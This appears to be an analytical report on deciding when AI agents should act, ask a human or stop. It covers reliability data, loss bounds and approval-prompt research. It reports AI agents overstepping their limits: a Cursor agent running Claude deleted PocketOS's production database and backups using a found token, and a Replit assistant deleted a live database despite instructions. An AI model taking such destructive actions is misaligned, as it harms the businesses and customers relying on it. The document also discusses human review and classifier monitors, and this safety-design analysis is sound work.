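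One of the original paper's main authors warned in a post for METR (2026) that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks shorter than that. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and checking is difficult. Extending the March curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but the author said nobody can fit a horizon at that level with the existing tasks. Doing so would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, and METR's whole set contained about 230.

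Part of the tenfold gap may come from the way METR fits its curves. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours, which narrowed the gap to between fourfold and fivefold. Although those few failures may distort the fit, they matter a great deal to anyone planning to give the model thousands of easy tasks.

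METR also chose self-contained tasks that software can score automatically. Its November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker where success depended on judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

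Figures from inside OpenAI are also lower than the benchmark suggests. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, by October 2026 agents there completed 46% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours without human intervention, and 35% of those estimated at four to eight hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and a person may intervene in a task the agent would have finished anyway. But the gap is a good reason for an organisation to measure errors on its own work before deciding how much to delegate.

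### Agents that succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday

An average success rate also conceals whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, which included refunds and changes to bookings. Their score for the consistency of outcomes on one task is

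consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. All the models scored low on consistency. Across about two years of new models, overall reliability (which also covers sensitivity to rewording and how well an agent predicts its own failures) improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

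The difference affects how a shop can limit its losses. If an agent always mishandles gift returns, the shop can send those to a clerk, but if it mishandles one refund in ten at random, there is no category of refund to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They tested each model with only one set of supporting software per benchmark, so a better-designed product might behave more consistently.

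In the customer-service tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues still left safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average.

### Error budgets and their limits

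Engineers who run online services have a well-established way to decide how much failure to accept. They set a target, such as being available 99.9% of the time, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days. While some of the budget remains, the team can release new features quickly. Once outages have used it up, the team holds back new releases and works on reliability instead. Because they agree on the budget in advance, the people who want speed and the people who want stability don't have to argue after every outage.

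An error budget suits downtime better than actions, because minutes of downtime are much alike, whereas wrong actions vary in the harm they do. If a shop allowed its refund assistant one error in 1,000, a small wrong refund would count the same as a large one. The shop could set the budget in pounds instead, but that would not cover harm that is hard to price, such as disclosing a customer's illness.

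A monthly budget suits permanent harm even less well. A service's downtime allowance resets to 43.2 minutes each month, but the reset doesn't restore a company's lost customer records. For actions that could cause permanent harm, a sensible budget may be zero, which means the organisation has to make them impossible or have someone check them beforehand.

The people who bear the loss may also have had no say in the budget. A website owner who accepts 43 minutes of downtime loses sales during that time, and so has some reason to choose carefully. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list gained nothing from the assistant that took it. An organisation can accept losses of its own money, but if it counts only those, it will tolerate too much loss to other people.

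An error budget also depends on detecting failures. Monitoring software usually detects a website outage within minutes, but a shop that counts only the errors customers complain about will miss most of its overpayments to customers, since few people complain about receiving too much.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Average loss determines whether a system is worth running, while worst-case loss determines whether the organisation could survive a single large failure. Average loss also helps decide when to ask a person, since asking is worthwhile only if it avoids more loss than it costs. A shop that loses £800 a day loses £292,000 a year, which it can plan for and perhaps recover in saved wages. A fault that costs £1 million once in ten years averages only £100,000 a year, but it would bankrupt a shop with £500,000 in the bank the first time it happened.

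Testing can estimate the average loss fairly well, but it reveals little about rare disasters. A trial of 1,000 refunds without a disaster doesn't rule out a disaster rate of three in 1,000, because at that rate about one trial in 20 would still have no disasters. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the shop would need about three million refunds without a disaster. Limiting how large a disaster can become is usually much cheaper.

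For a fault that does damage continuously, the limit is

loss ≤ *r* × *T*

where *r* is the highest rate of damage and *T* is the time to stop. The manager doesn't need to know how likely the fault is. If the shop's 1,000 refunds average £40 and arrive evenly through the day, it pays out about £28 a minute. If it takes two hours to detect a fault and halt the assistant, the shop can lose at most about £3,300, even if every refund in that time is wrong.

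This works only if something limits the rate, because a fault that pays each refund repeatedly could spend far more than £28 a minute. The loss also can't exceed the value of everything the system can reach, which here is the balance of the refund account. This second limit matters most when a single action can destroy everything at once, because no stop would be fast enough.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

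In 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August that year, a fault in its automated trading software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software involved no AI model, but it acted faster than people could follow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stockbrokers, reconstructs the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

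The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to the old code that an order was complete, and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code ran and kept sending smaller orders to the market, however many shares Knight had already traded. Knight made four million trades in 397 million shares from 212 customer orders.

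Knight's $460 million loss averaged about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes the program ran, or $170,000 a second. The final loss depended on what happened to the value of the positions Knight had accumulated. At the average rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

Knight lacked controls at several points. Nobody had to check the technician's work, and the SEC found that a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event. At about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began emailing staff about an error involving the old code. It sent 97 emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

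Once trading began, no control compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and nothing halted the program when its output became abnormal. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, including both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for certain strategies of one trading group.

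The monitoring tool raised no alarms, so staff had to notice problems themselves. It also didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff still saw the positions building up when the market opened, but they spent much of the 45 minutes trying to understand the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, though staff could have disconnected it without knowing what was wrong.

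Knight's trading also left some other investors with worse prices than they would otherwise have got. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate quotes in the live market. It changed the system involved but didn't consider what would stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

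### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A single action can do as much damage to a small company as 45 minutes of trading did to a large one. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's working database and the backups stored with it. He wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

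The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found. PocketOS's staff hadn't realised the token gave that much access.

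Several caps on the loss were missing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's complaints that Railway required no confirmation before deleting a volume, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued tokens that worked across environments. A confirmation step, separate backups or tokens limited to one environment could each have prevented the deletion or made it much less harmful.

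A person had at most nine seconds to stop the deletion, and realistically none. Nobody received a warning before the agent sent the request, and a single request could not be stopped halfway. Someone watching the screen might have read the command in that time, but would then have needed a way to cancel a deletion already under way. Response time hardly mattered, because the loss depended on what one request could delete.

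Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* adds that the latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's rental-company customers. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered, but advises caution about the details because some came from the chatbot itself. The agent wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. A language model's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the safeguards were missing whether or not that explanation is accurate.

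### Limiting what the system can reach

An isolated environment confines the system to a copy of the data, with no connection to the real records. If the system damages the copy, the organisation loses only the time it takes to make another. Someone has to keep the copy realistic and transfer approved results to the real system, which adds delay. Isolation cannot be used for work whose purpose is an outside effect, such as paying a customer. Isolation failed at PocketOS because a token that worked in the test environment also worked on the live data.

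Narrow credentials restrict what the system can do wherever it runs. The shop could give its assistant a token that lets it read orders and refund up to £20 to the original card, but not delete anything or change a customer's bank details. The manager has to work out which permissions each job needs. If she allows too few, jobs stop halfway and staff are tempted to grant a broad token to get them finished. The assistant can also still make mistakes within its permissions, such as paying 1,000 wrong refunds of £20 each.

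A token without permission to delete data makes any attempted deletion fail, while a written instruction only makes the attempt less likely. Rabanser and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Undoing and delaying

Backups limit data loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. If a company backs up every night and can restore the result, it loses at most a day's records to a deletion, plus the time spent restoring the rest. The company pays for storage and for regular test restores. Without those tests, it may discover during an emergency that the backup doesn't work. Anything that can delete the original must not be able to delete the backup. Backups also restore only data, so they can't undo the disclosure when the assistant emails the wrong person.

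Delayed execution leaves time to cancel an action before it takes effect. A database can mark records as deleted and keep them for a week before erasing them. This causes little inconvenience when nobody is waiting for the erasure, although the company must not keep data longer than the law allows. Delaying a payment makes the customer wait. A delay also reduces losses only if a person or software checks for mistakes before it ends. If a shop holds refunds for an hour but doesn't review them until the next morning, customers wait longer and the shop's losses stay the same.

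### Limiting the rate

Spending and rate limits set *r* in the bound. Suppose the shop's owner can accept a loss of £1,000 from one fault, and staff take two hours to detect and stop it. The limit would have to be £500 an hour. But the shop normally refunds about £1,667 an hour, so the assistant could handle less than a third of its refunds. For the assistant to handle them all, staff would have to detect and stop a fault within 36 minutes, or the owner would have to accept a loss of about £3,300. A busy hour would need a still higher limit, or honest customers would have to wait.

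Loss limits fail when they are set on the wrong quantity. Ten assistants with a limit of £500 an hour each can together lose £5,000 an hour, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. An assistant that overpays by £10 an hour will stay below any workable hourly limit, but will cost the shop £87,600 if nobody notices for a year. Only later audits are likely to find such slow losses.

Staged release limits the rate by giving a new system a small share of the work first. If the assistant handles 1% of refunds for a week, that is 70 refunds, and the shop loses £2,800 if all of them are wrong. But most customers have to wait longer for the improvement, and a small trial usually reveals only common faults. A fault that affects one refund in 1,000 has about a 7% chance of appearing among 70.

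Knight released its new code in stages too, adding it to a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the trading programme the code was written for didn't open until 1 August, so the earlier stages presumably didn't include the orders that would have exposed the missing installation. Staging protects an organisation only if each stage includes realistic work and someone checks the results before the next stage begins.

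### Stopping

An emergency stop shortens *T* only if someone is available to use it and has the authority to do so before finding the cause. The organisation loses service while the system is off, and staff who have been blamed for an unnecessary stop may hesitate next time. Stopping can also leave work half finished. If the assistant has sent a payment but not recorded it, a clerk who finishes the job by hand may pay the customer twice. The system therefore needs a way to check which actions took effect.

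Software can trigger the stop when spending or output crosses a threshold, which would have cut most of the 45 minutes Knight took to stop. But spending and output also rise on busy days, so the organisation must accept either some unnecessary stops or some extra loss. It can also use a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, to block dangerous actions before they run, although the classifier will miss some.

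Several caps protect better than one, provided they don't fail for the same reason. If a permission check lets through one deletion in 100 and a backup fails one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000, but only if the failures are independent. PocketOS kept its live data and backups on one volume, and one token could delete both.

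## When a system should act, ask or stop

Limits on loss don't determine which permitted actions need a person's approval. Suppose a software company runs a coding assistant that can change its live systems, and an engineer answers the approval prompts. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong (in the refund formula, *q* was the share of actions checked). Let *L* be the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the chance that the engineer catches a wrong action when asked, and *c* the loss from asking her, including the delay and the use of her attention.

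### What a question is worth

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it asks, the company pays *c* and still suffers from the wrong actions that the engineer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *q* × *L* × (1 − *d*). Asking is cheaper when

*q* × *L* × *d* > *c*

which is the same as *L* > *c* / (*q* × *d*).

Suppose one action in 200 is wrong (*q* = 0.5%) and asking an engineer takes about three minutes of her time, which costs $5 at $100 an hour. If she catches 80% of wrong actions, asking is worth the cost when the possible loss exceeds $1,250. Real reviewers may catch far fewer. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking would be worth the cost only when the possible loss exceeded roughly $7,350.

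She will also refuse some actions that were correct. If her false-alarm rate is *f*, and each wrongly refused action costs the company *B* in lost work, asking pays when

*q* × *L* × *d* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*

If she refuses 2% of correct actions and each refusal costs $100, every prompt costs about $2 more, which raises the two thresholds to about $1,750 and $10,300.

### Ask less, or repair the review

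By this arithmetic, the worse the engineer is at spotting wrong actions, the less often the assistant should ask her. That is uncomfortable, because it makes a reviewer's carelessness a reason to give the assistant more freedom.

This result depends partly on holding *c* at $5. Careless review is usually quick, and if the engineer clicks "allow" after five seconds and the prompt has no other cost, asking her costs about 14 cents. Even at 13.6% detection, asking is then worthwhile when the possible loss is above about $200. But as with the refunds, most of the delay often remains even when the reviewer reads quickly.

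The same figures also support improving the review instead. If an action could lose the company $5,000 and the expected loss is $25, an engineer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents $3.40 of that expected loss but costs $5. An engineer who catches 80% prevents $20, so the company could spend up to $20 on each prompt, four times as much, before asking stopped being worthwhile. It could give the engineer more time to read, show her what the command would change, or send the prompt to someone who knows the system better.

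What the assistant asks about may matter too. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but it is weak evidence that they catch more errors in them, because users may reject a safe plan when they wanted something else. A company that cuts prompts without first trying to improve them is assuming that *d* cannot be changed.

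### When prompts multiply

Detection also fell during Anthropic's experiment, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With *q* and *c* as before, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $5,900 at the start of the session, and $20,000 by the end.

Asking about every action can therefore prevent less loss than asking about only a few. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 actions in a day. Ten are risky, each with a 2% chance of losing $10,000, and 90 are routine, each with a 0.1% chance of losing $100. The expected loss is $2,000 from the risky actions and $9 from the routine ones. Assume for simplicity that the engineer catches 17% of errors in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and that the risky actions are spread evenly through the day.

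| The assistant asks about | Average detection | Expected loss prevented | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 11% | about $221 | $500 |
| The ten risky actions | 17% | $340 | $50 |

The 90 routine prompts prevent about $1 of loss from routine actions but add $120 of loss from risky ones. Each prompt costs more than $5 because it also makes the engineer a little less likely to catch the next dangerous command. Asking about only the ten risky actions prevents more loss as long as they account for at least 65% of the total (11% divided by 17%). Below that share, asking about all 100 actions would prevent more loss, but at ten times the cost.

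All this assumes that the prompts themselves wear the engineer down. If she is tired from a long day instead, fewer prompts won't restore her attention.

One response is to ration questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent an interruption budget, a maximum number of questions it may choose to ask after the user's initial request. It also adds a penalty for questions whose answers are unlikely to be useful, to discourage the agent from asking them even when it has budget left. When many questions arise, however, the agent may reach a fixed maximum before it can ask an important one.

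### Leaving the action undone

The assistant can also stop, and either look for a safer method or leave the job to a person. Let *V* be the expected benefit of the action, assuming that wrong actions bring no benefit. Then acting is worth *V* − *q* × *L*, asking is worth *V* − *q* × *L* × (1 − *d*) − *c*, and stopping is worth nothing. If *V* is $50 and the engineer never refuses a correct action, the best choice depends on the possible loss as follows.

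| Errors the engineer catches | Act if the loss is below | Ask if the loss is between | Stop if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1,250 | $1,250 and $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 17% | $5,900 | $5,900 and $10,800 | $10,800 |
| 13.6% | $7,350 | $7,350 and $10,400 | $10,400 |
| 5% | $10,000 | never | $10,000 |

Poor review narrows the range of actions the assistant should ask about. It should take more of the lower-risk actions without asking, and more of the higher-risk ones should be ruled out. With a good reviewer, the assistant can propose an action that might lose $20,000, because she will probably catch it if it is wrong. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong actions, the same action isn't worth taking, with or without her approval. A company that removes prompts because review is poor should also withdraw the assistant's permission for its most dangerous actions.

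### Where the rule comes from

Engineers faced a simpler version of this problem in pattern recognition. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, can reject an unclear envelope and leave it to a clerk. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for rejecting and described how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. If a misread envelope costs $1 and a rejection costs five cents, the machine should read only envelopes it is at least 95% sure of. In the terms used here, it should reject when *q* × *L* > *c*. The detection rate is not in this formula because a rejection costs the same however well the clerk reads the envelope.

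Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) made asking a separate option. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which had the highest expected utility, meaning the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The values below are illustrative, on his scale from zero to one.

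| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 67%, and act above that. Both thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying, and lowering its value from 0.2 to zero means LookOut should act only above 75%. If the user is in a hurry, a missed appointment matters more, and lowering its value from 0.3 to 0.1 makes asking worthwhile from 22%. If questions become more annoying, the range for asking can disappear. For example, if both values for asking fall by 0.15, LookOut should do nothing below 46% and act above it.

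Horvitz also designed LookOut to do only part of a task when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

Users could answer LookOut's questions because they knew what they wanted. An engineer asked to approve a command on a live server has to judge whether the command is safe, and may not know. *d* therefore matters much more for semi-autonomous systems than it did for LookOut.

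Recent work applies the same reasoning to language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking a question mid-task as a problem about the value of information, an idea it traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it might change the decision, so a prompt to an engineer who always clicks "allow" has no value. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed confidence thresholds because developers have to tune them for each task. Their agents instead weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds.

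### Learning when to defer

LookOut's designers supplied its values, whereas researchers on "learning to defer" train a model to recognise which cases to hand over, using records of how an expert decided similar ones. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the system makes the fewest errors by deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Unlike Chow's rule, this takes account of the expert's accuracy. The model should keep a case it has a 70% chance of getting right if the expert has only a 60% chance, but hand over a case it has a 95% chance of getting right if the expert has a 99% chance.

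They also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. If the expert is excellent at the common cases, a simple model is more useful specialising in the rare ones than being mediocre at both. The method still fits approval prompts imperfectly, because the expert in these studies decides from scratch, while the engineer sees what the assistant has proposed and may be inclined to accept it.

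An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so the false-alarm rate in the asking rule rose from about 17% to 28%. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers to the expert less when those decisions get worse. It can learn this only from cases it deferred and for which someone later established the correct answer.

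*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for how each question tires the person who answers it. The system counts the cases it has sent to the person and tries to save their attention for those where it will help most. On one set of images, the model alone was right 65% of the time, while the simulated people were right 80% to 100% of the time at their best and 40% to 50% when exhausted. It might therefore be better to send a difficult image to the person early in a session but leave the same image to the model later.

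Both methods outperformed versions that ignored these changes, but both teams tested them on simulated experts. Zhang and colleagues built the fatigue into the simulation and assumed that nobody recovers during a session. Instead of sending the tired engineer's cases to the model, a company could also let her take a break or bring in a second engineer.

### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study what would lead an AI system to ask of its own accord. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee. The human can change or halt the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave the human no way to override an AI that acts without asking, to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

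Their main theorem applies when the game is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever one player alone changes its behaviour, its own expected value changes by exactly as much as a single function, Φ, that is the same for both players. The theorem also requires what they call the ask-burden assumption, that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Suppose the AI gains by acting at a step where it used to ask. Φ then rises by the amount of the AI's gain. The human's value changes by the same amount plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's behaviour, and the ask-burden assumption keeps that remainder from being negative, so the human can't be worse off.

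The guarantee depends mostly on these conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give the AI and the human identical rewards, and then whatever benefits one obviously benefits the other, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. If private interests can shift each player's reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the future. At γ = 0.99, the value in one of their experiments, the bound is 400κ, so even a small divergence of interests weakens the guarantee considerably.

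A second theorem covers the case where both players share a reward that includes penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If the players can avoid unsafe actions entirely, one of their safe strategies uses the least oversight. Under that strategy, neither player alone can reduce oversight further without risking an unsafe action. To apply the theorem, someone must specify which actions are unsafe.

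In the paper's most realistic test, two language models learned the two roles on 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user hadn't said clearly who was invited. On tasks held back from training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. However, a language model played the human, and asking combined with oversight always avoided the violation in the simulation, so the detection rate was in effect 100%. The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate their questions when review works, but it doesn't show what they would learn from a reviewer who misses most of the dangerous commands.

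### If the system misjudges its own odds

The easiest way to estimate *q*, the chance of error, is to use the model's own confidence, but that may be wrong. The assistant is then least likely to ask about the mistakes it makes confidently. If it puts the chance of error at 0.1% when it is really 0.5%, it will ask a reviewer who catches 80% of errors only about losses above $6,250, when it should ask about any above $1,250.

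Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. A company could similarly estimate *q* for each type of action from its records instead of using the model's own estimate. Such records take time to build. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of a new type of action are wrong, the company would need about 600 correct ones in a row. Asking a reviewer about all 600 would cost $3,000, and someone would also have to check the outcomes, because the reviewer could miss most of the errors.

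### If the loss is unknown or ruinous

A manager often can't estimate *L*, but with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, she only has to decide whether the action could plausibly cost more than $1,250.

If she can't decide even that, she can use the worst loss the assistant's permissions allow. This is safe for any single action, but over a whole day it can make review less reliable. Almost any command on a live database could in principle destroy it, so the assistant would ask about nearly everything and wear out the reviewer. The company has to narrow the permissions first, so that only a few actions have a bad worst case.

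The rule also fails for ruinous losses, because the rule works with averages. Suppose an action brings in $10,000 on average but has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and losing $1 million, which would bankrupt the company. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the expected loss is $1,000, so the action is profitable on average. But a company that approved 100 such actions in a year would have almost a one in ten chance of bankruptcy that year. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the action is still profitable on average, but the chance of bankruptcy rises to about one in three.

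The usual fix is a hard prohibition, which applies however large the estimated benefit. Anthropic calls its version "hard denies". The classifier that checks Claude Code's actions is designed never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do so has to leave the mode that uses the classifier or run the command herself. Prohibitions block some legitimate work, and users may switch off the whole mechanism if it blocks them often. Prohibitions also cover only the disasters that somebody thought to list. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

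### If waiting does the harm

The cost of asking includes delay, which can outweigh the other costs in an emergency. Suppose the company is losing $100 a minute because its website is down, and the engineer takes 15 minutes to answer. Asking now costs about $1,505. If *q* is still 0.5% and the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, the assistant should repair the site without asking unless the repair could do more than $376,000 of damage. But *q* is probably higher in an emergency, because the system is already behaving abnormally. If one repair in ten would go wrong, the threshold drops to about $19,000.

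Designers also have to choose what happens if nobody answers. When a user ignored LookOut's question, it apologised and disappeared. Stopping was a good default there, since the user lost only a little convenience. The broken website has no safe state to stop in, because losses continue until someone repairs it.

A partial fix is to authorise in advance a small, reversible step that reduces the harm while the assistant waits for an answer. For instance, the assistant could put up a holding page that takes orders by email and leave the database alone until the engineer replies. Someone has to work out such steps before the emergency, and a false alarm will sometimes take down a site that was working.

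### Decisions owed to a person

Some decisions belong to a person even when a calculation of losses and savings favours automation. An employer deciding whether to dismiss someone, or an agency deciding whether to stop a disability benefit, can estimate the harm from errors and the staff time needed. But the person affected may still have a claim to be heard by someone who can make an exception and is accountable for the result. The defence project is an extreme case, because national law reserves responsibility for lethal decisions to humans.

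The Oversight Game's ask-burden assumption, that being asked is a burden with no value of its own, rules these cases out. Learning to defer also handles them badly, because it would move a case from a tired official to a more accurate model when the claimant is owed an official who isn't tired.

The solution is to list these decisions beforehand and send each one to a person who has enough time to consider it. This adds wage costs and delay, and may reduce accuracy. If the model makes fewer mistakes than people do, requiring a human decision will harm some claimants whom the model would have treated correctly. The organisation can reduce these drawbacks by letting the system grant claims itself and sending every proposed refusal to an official, since few people want a hearing before they receive what they asked for. The official must be free to overturn the refusal and have enough time to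 judge whether to do so.

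## What human reviewers catch and miss

Whether an approval prompt is worthwhile depends largely on what share of problems the reviewer catches. Software logs record how often reviewers approve, which is easier to count but much less informative.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure repeated in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users click through without reading. But careful review can also produce a high approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

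Suppose two engineers each answer 1,000 approval prompts, one of them for a dangerous command, and each approves 97%. One engineer refuses the dangerous command and 29 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. The other refuses 30 at random, so he has a 3% chance of catching the dangerous one. Their shared approval rate therefore doesn't measure how well either of them detects danger. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because either less careful reviewing or better commands could have caused it.

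Approval rates also leave out actions that users have exempted from review. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it covered tools such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

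Part of the gap between the rejection rates for plans (39%) and single actions (3%) would exist even if users reviewed both with equal care. A plan is easy to change because the assistant hasn't started work, and users have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that a bank's claim to have a person approve every material action should fail if the logs show reflexive acceptance. An approval rate can't show whether a reviewer accepts proposals reflexively, so somebody has to know which proposals were dangerous and count how many of them the reviewer refused.

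### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic did this in the experiment that produced the 13.6% detection rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

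The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands the automatic reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If a command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, barely more than the automatic reviewer alone, because the testers seldom caught what it missed.

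Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

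Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the misses. If every tester had done as well as testers early in a session, they would have caught about 179 of the commands instead of 143, and still approved about 874.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to justify making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers were paid to work on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who sees the name of her company's customer database in a delete command is more likely to notice and has more reason to care. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real users could therefore do better or worse than 13.6%. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

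### Detection when bad actions are common

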